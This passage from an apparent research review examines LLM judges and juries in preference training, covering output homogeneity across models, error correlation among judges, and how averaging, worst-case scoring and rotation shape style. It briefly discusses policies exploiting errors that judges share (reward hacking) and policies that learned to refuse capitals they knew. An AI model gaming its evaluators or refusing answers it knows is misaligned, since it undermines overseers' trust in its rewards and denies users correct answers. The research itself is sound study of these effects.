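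The judge's own log-probabilities are a poor measure of similarity on their own, since formulaic text can inflate them. A classifier like the one that identified Li and colleagues' students would be a useful addition, along with simple counts of length, lists and stock phrases. Fine-tuning further copies of the policy directly on each judge's answers would show how similar they become through deliberate imitation, as a baseline for the similarity that comes from training on the judge's verdicts.

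Researchers would also need to record which styles each judge scores highest on a fixed set of texts, since these can differ from the styles the judge writes in. They should train several copies of the policy with each judge, because a policy trained with GRPO can settle on a style by chance.

None of this requires new methods. At the prices in *Autorubric*, judging ten runs would cost about $120, not counting the raters' wages and the computing power to train the policies. Xu et al. and Zhang et al. have already trained copies of one policy with different judges. If they kept the outputs, they could make a first comparison by having each judge answer the same questions, although fixed rubrics and a compressed notation leave much less room for style than letters or stories would.

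## Whether shared judges make different developers' models alike

Shared judges can make models alike only if many developers rely on the same few judges, models from different developers write alike, and the judges are part of the reason. Good evidence shows that developers of open models relied on a few judges up to about 2024, but the evidence since then is patchy. Models from different developers give similar answers, though the similarity is less striking than the best-known study suggested. Researchers have hardly tested whether shared judges contribute to it.

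### Which judges developers use

GPT-4 was the only judge for UltraFeedback, the dataset that Cui and colleagues built and Zephyr's developers used. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared UltraFeedback with other preference datasets and found that it gave the best results overall. The team also trained separately on answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in UltraFeedback. The results suggested that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote them, so developers who used the dataset were relying heavily on GPT-4's judgement.

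The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, adapted the UltraFeedback procedure for its own models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o labelled the answers instead of GPT-4. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that these labels cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, and proposes a method that doesn't need a judge. A small model writes every preferred answer and an even smaller model writes every rejected one, so the ranking depends only on which model wrote the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pairs made this way and pairs judged by a GPT model improved different skills, so Ai2 combined them.

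The range of judges has widened since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used language models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, to label data for its reward models. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which is about agents that write research reports, used a Qwen3.5 model that anyone can download.

A list of the judges' names would understate how much their preferences have in common, because some new judges learn from older ones. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a judge to imitate the scores and explanations of "a strong model". *R-Align* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to check the reasoning of new judges during their training. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to consult so often, so the team chose gpt-oss-120b after measuring how well several open models agreed with Gemini.

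Much less is public about the most widely used commercial models. In its account of the goblin habit, for example, OpenAI does not say whether a language model gave the reward. No one appears to have published a list of which developers use which judges, so nobody outside the companies can say how many current models were trained with the same judge.

### How alike the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean unrelated.

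In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, both described a phone case with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

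Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study had no suitable baseline, because it compared these figures only with the similarity of answers to different requests. Two answers to one request share a subject, a language and usually a rough length, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used the original study's data to measure the similarity of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers by idea once with a language model and once by grouping the embeddings.

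| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, same model | Above 0.8 | 61% |

(The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to make answers more varied.)

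Pairs of answers in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This effect is real but much smaller than it appeared in the comparison with unrelated requests. The 61 percent figure also describes repeated answers from a single model, so it is weak evidence about whether developers' models are converging. The lowest average similarities that Jiang and colleagues found between different models, around 0.71, are no higher than is typical for answers with different ideas.

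Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the study's main example, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. The original team shared the 43 models' answers with them. Of these answers, 90 percent used a river and 3 percent used weaving. The models had one dominant idea and many rare ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve subjects with newer models, time was among the least varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may share a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not settle whether the hivemind is real.

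The figure of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. All 50 would come from one model if every model wrote in its own distinct way, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 independent writers.

### Comparisons with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models' answers with people's. For each of 390 prompts in 13 languages, they used about three answers that volunteers had written for an open dataset and collected 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

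Length may explain part of this gap, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues found that cutting the answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap for repeated answers from one model. They did not run that check on answers from different models, which they compared using only one kind of embedding.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings and length by asking for a single word. The study gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, repeating each request eight times per model. The models answered "oak" for a tree 95 percent of the time and "hammer" for a tool just as often. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of all replies. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

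For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with published data on the first examples people think of. The most common answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' replies and 36 percent of the people's. Only 31 percent of people began with "oak". "Orange" was the first fruit for 14 percent of people, but the models named it in 3 of 828 replies.

To separate repetition within a model from agreement between models, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer still accounted for 75 percent of the models' answers, compared with 34 percent of people's. This is the strongest evidence that models from different developers make the same choices. The human data are limited because they come from American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. One-word answers also provide no evidence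 about tone or layout.

The models are not just repeating the most common words in the language. Their usual answer was also the most common word in the language, out of all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but of the 828 replies naming a vegetable, only 4 were "potato" and 92 percent were "carrot".

### Why the baseline matters

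When questions have right answers, researchers often use chance rather than people as the baseline for models' agreement, as Goel and colleagues did with their CAPA measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the result depends on how researchers define chance.

Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly. If one model's being right were independent of the other's, they would be both right or both wrong on 58 percent of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95 percent of them right, while half are hard, and each gets 45 percent right. Two models that are independent on every question would then agree in this way on 70.5 percent of questions. The extra 12.5 points come from differences in question difficulty, but a baseline that ignores difficulty would count them as evidence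 that the models are alike.

Jo and colleagues studied 72 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they added question difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement that earlier methods had found shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

The correction can also hide a real resemblance. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed related. The resemblance reappeared as the team added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

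Models can also respond alike in open-ended writing because some requests have an obvious answer. Schaeffer and colleagues note that people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often give the same answer too. A single similarity score therefore can't show whether judges matter, whatever the baseline. Researchers need to measure how similarity changes when the judge changes.

### What could make the models alike

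Jiang and colleagues found one way judges could make different developers' models more alike. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, scores from language-model judges, and measures of how familiar the text was to various models. All three matched the human ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally and among those they disagreed about. If developers share a judge that favours one of two equally good answers, training would push their models toward that answer.

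This result is weaker than it looks, because any imperfect measure does worse on similar cases. A cheap thermometer can tell July from January but may misrank the temperatures of days in the same week. Jiang and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show that different judges would pick the same answer from two equally good ones.

Several other things could make models alike without any shared judge, and each should leave a different trace.

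| Possible cause | When the similarity should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared judges | During training on the judges' verdicts | Different judges |
| Similar pretraining text | In the base model | Different pretraining text |
| Copying other models' answers | During training on those answers | Answers from people or other sources |
| Competition on the same leaderboards | Over successive releases, under any judge | Different tests of success |

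In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed four Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models through post-training, using Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, a model's answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and the final round of reinforcement learning raised this similarity only modestly. The requests that drew the most uniform answers after fine-tuning nearly always drew the most uniform answers at later stages too.

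Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning creates such habits or reveals them. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five subjects in the test. The model still developed a favourite image for most of these subjects. Including one metaphor that used the favourite image in the training data raised that image's share to between 48 and 92 percent. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn that image.

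Even base models strongly favored a particular metaphor for time once a prompt made them sound like an assistant. After the words "Sure! Happy to help", Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87 percent of cases. The base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of cases, respectively.

So the base models had strong but different habits. Among the 43 finished models in Jiang and colleagues' data, by contrast, 90 percent of answers used a river metaphor and fewer than 5 percent used a thief. This suggests that something after pretraining makes models more alike. The comparison is rough, though, because the base models completed a sentence that began "time is", which may invite the stock phrase "time is a thief".

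Parikh measured agreement with other developers' models at each stage of training. The table shows how often each version gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

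All three models moved furthest toward the common answers during supervised fine-tuning. Tulu 3 was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts during DPO, and at that stage it moved slightly away from those answers. The Olmo models moved toward them during DPO, but Olmo 3's preference data also included pairs that no judge had compared. These results give no evidence that a shared judge produced most of the agreement.

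The first step is partly explained by base models being bad at answering questions directly. When Parikh looked at the probabilities that base models gave to the panel's most popular answers, the usual winner already ranked first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. Some answers do seem to appear later in training. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the model picked it 14 percent of the time after fine-tuning, 7 percent after DPO and 2 percent after reinforcement learning.

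Pretraining alone doesn't determine how conventional a finished model will be. DeepSeek built its V3-0324 and V3.2 models on the same base, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7.

These tests mostly measure which answer a model picks, and their results may not apply to style. Fortier and colleagues noticed that models used more formatting, such as bold type, after the final round of reinforcement learning. They describe that round as rewarding correct answers, so a judge's preferences may not explain the added formatting either.

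Copying between models could also explain the large step at fine-tuning, because developers often fine-tune on text from other companies' models. Copying can continue during preference training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models among those whose answers went into OLMo 2's preference data. When one of these answers is preferred, training moves the policy toward the text of the model that wrote it, whichever model was the judge.

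The pairs made without a judge show how easily these two influences can be confused. In those pairs, the preferred answer was simply the larger model's. At the 80th percentile in Olmo 3's data, the two answers differed in length by 538 tokens in pairs judged by GPT and by 564 tokens in pairs with no judge. A developer who saw only the first figure might blame GPT for favouring long answers, even though the gap was about as large without a judge.

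Habits can also spread through preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models became more likely to agree with users after training on preference pairs about neutral subjects. In the original version of these pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one.

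The choice of answers to compare can also matter a lot. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained the same base model on answer pairs selected in different ways. UltraFeedback's selection method raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 7 points, while another method raised it by 29. Two developers with the same judge could therefore end up with quite different models if they gave it different answers to compare.

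Developers also compete on the same public leaderboards, which may push them toward whatever the rankings reward. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analyse this competition as a game in which developers divide their investment among several skills. Developers who turn investment into skill in the same way can end up with the same balance of strengths. If each has an advantage in a different skill, they may specialise instead.

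The team then examined ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 50th fell by 66 percent. Developers improved most where they lagged. A gap 10 points larger was followed by about 4.8 points of extra improvement. But their strengths still differed. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and skill, the developer was either above its expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter.

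These ratings measure how much voters like a model's answers, and two models can be equally popular without writing alike. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the changes. Still, human voters could draw many developers toward one style without any AI judge.

A shared judge can also influence models through checkpoint selection, which a list of training data would not show. If a developer keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on a leaderboard graded by GPT-4, such as AlpacaEval, GPT-4's preferences affect the final model even if another judge supplied every reward. As a small example, Fortier and colleagues used the Tulu 3 reward model to choose among their fine-tuned checkpoints.

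### Experiments that change only the judge

The surest way to separate these causes is to change only the judge. Ai2 did this while developing *Tulu 3*, using five judges to label the same answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The resulting models had similar benchmark scores, but Ai2 did not measure their style. The judges may have had similar preferences, or their preferences may have differed in ways the benchmarks didn't measure.

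*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied only the judge, keeping the policy, data and settings fixed, but measured the outcome with a score from GPT-4o. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on preferences from UltraFeedback, two reward models, GPT-4o and other sources, and compared the resulting models by their win rates against GPT-4. Two policies could get the same score on either measure even if their writing was quite different.

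*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used different judges to train policies for creative writing, warns that judges with similar accuracy may still have different preferences. For example, two judges that each agree with people on 70 percent of pairs could be wrong about entirely different pairs, and would then disagree with each other on 60 percent of pairs. Models trained on their verdicts could develop very different styles.

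The experiments in *QUBRIC*, *DRT* and *TIGER* also changed the judge, but they used copies of one policy. Because those copies were alike from the start, the experiments can't show whether a shared judge makes different developers' models more alike.

That would take at least two starting models, preferably from different families, and two judges. Researchers would train each model under each judge, which gives four policies, and then compare the two families' answers to new prompts:

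effect of sharing a judge = average similarity when both families had the same judge − average similarity when they had different judges

Suppose two developers' models begin with a similarity of 50 out of 100. After training, the similarity is 65 if they had the same judge and 62 if they had different ones. Sharing a judge then accounts for 3 points of the 15-point increase. Using a separate judge for each developer would not prevent the other 12. If the similarity with different judges were 50 instead of 62, sharing a judge would account for the whole increase.

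### Telling a judge's style from a common one

Researchers would have to compare the models' answers with the judge's own to tell whether the extra similarity under a shared judge came from the models moving toward the judge's writing. The 12 points that don't depend on the choice of judge could come from better writing or a common chatbot style.

Parikh's data show signs of both habits shared across models and habits specific to one family. When models avoided the most popular answer, they mostly agreed on the second choice. For example, 91 percent of the condiments they named other than ketchup were mustard. Because this habit is so widespread, we can learn little from it about any one judge.

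Models from the same family shared rarer answers to some extent. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the census, 56 gave unusual answers that most resembled a relative's, compared with about 43 predicted by Parikh's statistical baseline. If judges pass on their own habits, models that learned from the same judge should also share its rare choices, even when they come from different families.

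Researchers could look for this now in open models whose developers have named their judges. They could group the models by judge and check whether each group shares more unusual words or layouts with its judge than with other models of the same period. The most informative models would be those whose judge wrote none of their training text. Models trained on UltraFeedback would be less informative, because GPT-4 both judged its responses and wrote some of them.

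## Whether a variety of judges helps

A developer concerned about one judge's bias can combine the verdicts of several judges, an arrangement called a jury. This cancels less of each judge's bias the more often the judges are biased in the same direction.

### The case for juries

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early argument for using a jury of models. Most evaluations at the time used GPT-4 alone. The team, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model scored an answer separately, and the team combined the scores by majority vote for questions with a reference answer and by averaging for open-ended requests.

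The jury agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions. On one set, the jury's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. Part of that gap came from GPT-4's instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. On another set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the jury. The jury's ranking of chatbots was closer to that of human voters than GPT-4's was, and the jury cost less than a seventh as much.

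On a set of multi-step questions, each judge overrated its own answers more than any other judge overrated them. The jury's deviations from the human scores varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points against 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Averaging the judges' scores dilutes self-preference. If one of three judges favours a text by 6 points and the others are neutral, the average is 2 points in its favour. Verga and colleagues used their jury only to evaluate finished models, not to train a policy.

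### What another judge adds

Suppose each judge's score is the answer's quality plus an error, which includes any taste that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose also that every judge's error has the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. This error correlation is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges always make the same mistakes. The average score of n judges then has an error variance of:

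σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

For independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² ÷ n. Comparing the two gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten are equivalent to about 1.7. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.8 here, so any number of such judges is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit would be 5.

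The formula gives how much the average score varies, assuming all the judges are equally reliable. It doesn't give how often a majority vote will be right, which also depends on each judge's accuracy.

### How often judges share mistakes

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compared 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which answer in each pair is better. The judges were right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but they shared errors at 7.7 times the rate expected of independent judges. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8 percent of pairs would both be wrong on about 0.6 percent. At 7.7 times that rate, both judges are wrong on about 5 percent, so the second repeats roughly six in ten of the first one's mistakes.

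Using judges from different companies did not help much. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and three Gemini models had one of 0.40. A leading model and a small open-weight model, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.07. (A judge from outside the policy's family may still be safer in other ways, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer of hidden traits from such judges.)

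Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed jury's majority vote was right on 91.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for a jury of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The small judges made more mistakes than the leading ones, as well as different ones. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading judges were much less accurate, the mixed jury was right on 71.3 percent and the three-model jury on 68.0 percent.

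Faulty labels could account for some of the correlation. If the benchmark marks the wrong answer as better, good judges will all seem to make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that random noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. If 2 percent of the labels were wrong, two independent judges with a true error rate of 7 percent would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.18. This is well below 0.56, so noise on this scale can't explain most of the result.

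A larger jury on a different task gave a similar result. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could raise that to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, so their mistakes seem to have been more varied.

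Kohli's jury had no clear advantage over its best member. It was right 72.0 percent of the time on the main set, against 71.8 percent for Qwen3-32B alone, and 77.7 percent of the time on another set, against 84.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels.

This fits the success of the earlier jury, which beat GPT-4 on a task where GPT-4 was one of the weaker judges. A developer usually can't tell in advance which judge will be best. A jury offers some protection against choosing a bad one, though this is a smaller benefit than nine independent judgments would provide.

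Similar overlap appears when models answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than that. But more accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the team accounted for whether the same company had made them.

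Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their CAPA measure. If it continues, juries of leading models will become more accurate but less varied. The same paper suggests that variety is useful in training. In 180 training runs, larger models trained on labels written by smaller ones gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. Those labels were answers to copy, so the result may not carry over to rewards.

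These studies measured mistakes on tasks with accepted answers, and judges' tastes in style could overlap more or less than their mistakes do. Chatbots' shared habits suggest considerable overlap, but Awuni and colleagues' finding that judges favour models from their own families shows that some tastes differ. The formula also applies to style, but nobody appears to have measured ρ for style.

### What averaging does to style

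The earlier example of a policy choosing between plain, list-like and florid answers shows which preferences a jury cancels. The judge in that example wrote floridly half the time. Suppose a second judge writes plain answers 20 percent of the time, lists 50 percent and florid answers 30 percent. If the reward averages the two judges' log-probabilities, the best policy becomes:

π_best(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × π_A(y)^(λ/2β) × π_B(y)^(λ/2β) × exp(q(y) ÷ β)

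Here π_A and π_B are the probabilities with which the two judges would write the answer. Each judge has half the weight it would have alone. With λ/β at 3 and equally good answers, the shares are:

| | Plain | List-like | Florid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Best policy, florid judge alone | 19% | 32% | 49% |
| Best policy, list-loving judge alone | 11% | 83% | 6% |
| Best policy, average of both judges | 17% | 62% | 21% |

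Adding the second judge cuts the share of florid answers from 49 to 21 percent. The judges' preferences between lists and florid answers are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the policy writes three lists for every florid answer, as the reference model did.

However, both judges rarely write plainly, and averaging them does not weaken their shared preference against plain answers. The share of plain answers falls from 60 to 17 percent, about as much as it does under either judge alone. Lists become the most common style mainly because the reference model already wrote more lists than florid answers. A developer who compared the new policy only with the florid judge's writing might conclude that the jury had solved the problem, even though the policy had lost most of its plain answers.

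Tastes that all the judges share are also hard to detect. Suppose every judge adds a point to answers that close with an offer of help. The scores would look the same if those answers really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check.

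### When the policy searches for errors

The effective number of judges describes their errors on a given set of answers. In training, the policy keeps writing new answers, and the reward favours those that the jury overrates. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple version of this, in which a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, the jury overrates the winner on average by at most:

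√(2 × v × ln K)

Here v is the variance of the jury's average error, and the formula leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Replacing one judge with three independent ones would lower this limit by 42 percent. With an error correlation of 0.56, three judges would lower it by only 16 percent, and choosing from 19 answers instead of 8 would cancel that reduction.

The actual overrating may be smaller than this upper limit. The result also covers only a single round of choosing from a fixed number of answers. Over a long training run, the policy changes in response to the jury's scores, and the jury may make larger errors on the policy's new answers than on its old ones.

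### Averaging, worst-case scoring and rotation

Averaging is only one way to combine judges. In worst-case scoring, an answer receives the lowest score any judge gives it. Under rotation, one judge scores each group of answers, and the developer switches judges between groups.

Worst-case scoring protects against a judge that overrates something. In the three-style example, it produces a policy that writes 31 percent plain answers, 52 percent lists and 17 percent florid answers. This policy stays closer to the reference model than under averaging, because a style that only one judge scores highly gets no extra reward. But if one judge is always a point harsher than the others, that judge alone usually determines the reward. A developer therefore needs to put the judges on a common scale before combining their scores this way.

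Requiring a unanimous vote is the yes-or-no version of worst-case scoring. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies this rule to database queries written by language models, accepting a query only when every judge agrees. This makes sense where a wrong acceptance would be harmful. But the rule protects less when judges make the same errors, and even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Because one judge's doubt is enough to reject an answer, a policy could also learn to avoid every kind of answer that any judge dislikes.

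Rotating judges takes about as much computation as using a single judge, since each answer gets only one verdict. If the judges switch often and the policy can't tell which one will score an answer, its expected reward is the average of the judges' scores, so in theory rotation and averaging have the same best policy. If each judge scores for a long stretch, the policy would instead drift toward the preferences of whichever judge is scoring at the time. If one judge always scored recipes and another always scored letters, the policy could learn a different style for each.

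In GRPO, averaging judges and rotating them can give different results even when the rotation is frequent, because GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose one judge adds 0.2 points for florid writing, another subtracts 0.2, and both add 0.02 for bulleted lists. The answers in a group are equally good, half are florid, and lists appear in half of the florid answers and half of the others. Averaging cancels the judges' preferences about florid writing and leaves only the 0.02 for lists. GRPO then scales up that difference, so an answer with a list gets an advantage 2 higher than one without.

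Under rotation, the larger preference about florid writing stays in each group's scores and raises their standard deviation, so the bonus for lists adds only about 0.2 to the advantage, a tenth as much. The preferences about florid writing still cancel over many groups, but they make individual updates noisier. When answers are equally good, a jury that removes the judges' disagreements can therefore give a small preference they share much more influence.

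Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining five scoring models, but did not test rotation. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each method chose one answer per problem. The chosen answer was correct 10.0 percent of the time with averaging, 10.8 percent with worst-case scoring, and 7.5 percent with the best single scorer. No method's accuracy differed reliably from that of plain averaging. But the best single scorer overrated its choices more than the average did, so averaging reduced errors that a policy could exploit.

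The small model rarely solved the problems, so the test had little power to distinguish between the methods. It also measured correctness rather than style. To compare the methods' effects on style, researchers would have to train a policy under each one and look at what it writes.

According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining reward models worked better if the models already differed before fine-tuning, although they all shared some faults. This agrees with Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Training several copies of one base model on the same preferences may therefore add little.

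### Juries in training

Yue and Vance found that policies trained with strict judges learned to reply "I don't know" when asked for the capitals of former states. They repeated the training with a jury, a majority vote of five judges from different developers, set to accept the same share of answers as the strict judges. The Qwen policy then refused to give 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy 95 percent.

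Four of the judges had also trained policies on their own. Their Qwen policies refused 53 to 82 percent of the capitals, and their Llama policies refused 89 to 98 percent. The vote therefore gave no protection, and for Qwen it did slightly more damage than any of the four. The judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of the four rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. The five-judge vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states.

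A majority vote can strengthen a tendency that the judges share. If five judges each reject 70 percent of the answers in a category, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority rejects 84 percent. Likewise, if each judge picks the florid one of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time, a majority of five picks it 59 percent of the time. A reward model trained on the majority's choices would give florid writing a bonus of about 0.38, compared with 0.2 for one judge.

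The vote magnifies real differences in quality by a similar factor, so the influence of style relative to quality changes little. But if β stays the same, the larger rewards move the policy further from the reference model in both style and quality. Averaging the judges' probabilities would leave the preference at 55 percent and avoid this effect.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether errors that judges share can reach a policy through DPO. They deliberately made some preference labels wrong, kept the pairs with enough agreement among the judges, and trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on them. Once the share of wrong labels reached 20 percent, the trained models separated better answers from worse ones by a smaller margin. Any change in how often they preferred the better answer was too small to detect. The result suggests that keeping only pairs on which judges agree, a common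 way to clean preference data, can let shared errors through.

Adding judges may not stop a policy from exploiting a weakness they share, since the persuasive wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also misled judges from other model families.

### Variety between developers

A jury can reduce the influence of any one judge on a model. But if all developers use the same jury, it can make their models more alike.

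Suppose one developer starts with the reference model from the three-style example, and another starts with a model that writes 10 percent plain answers, 70 percent lists and 20 percent florid answers. When both models answer the same prompt, their answers have the same style 29 percent of the time. After both developers train with the two-judge jury, that figure rises to 52 percent, because the jury moves the first model away from plain answers and toward lists, which the second model already favoured.

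If the developers instead split the two judges between them, the answers match 33 or 39 percent of the time, depending on who uses which. Each model then takes on more of its own judge's habits, but the two models stay more distinct. Other starting points would give different figures, and separate judges can sometimes bring models closer together. Even so, the example shows that developers can't infer how varied the whole market is from how varied a single jury is.

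Different judge models are also less independent than they seem. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. But 20 employers who choose their models independently can still turn away many of the same people.

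Two developers who choose their judges independently could face the same problem, especially if both choose from the few most capable models. To increase variety across developers, they would need judges with different preferences, which they would have to check by comparing the judges' choices between equally good answers.

### Correcting a single judge

A developer can try to correct its existing judge instead of adding others. In the study that tested 20 judges on equally good answers, having the judges assess several aspects of an answer separately reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average. That figure describes the judges' choices, not how a policy trained on the corrected verdicts would write.

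In the three-style example, if such a correction weakened all of the florid judge's tastes by 31.5 percent, λ/β would fall from 3 to about 2.1. The florid share would fall from 49 to 34 percent, compared with 21 percent under the jury. The share of plain answers would rise from 19 to 31 percent, compared with 17 percent under the jury. A jury works well against tastes on which the judges disagree, while a correction can also weaken a taste that other judges share.

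A small judge trained on a stronger model's verdicts may need correcting too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that such a judge can inherit the stronger model's preference for its own text. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and another on GPT-3.5's, then tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written a better one.

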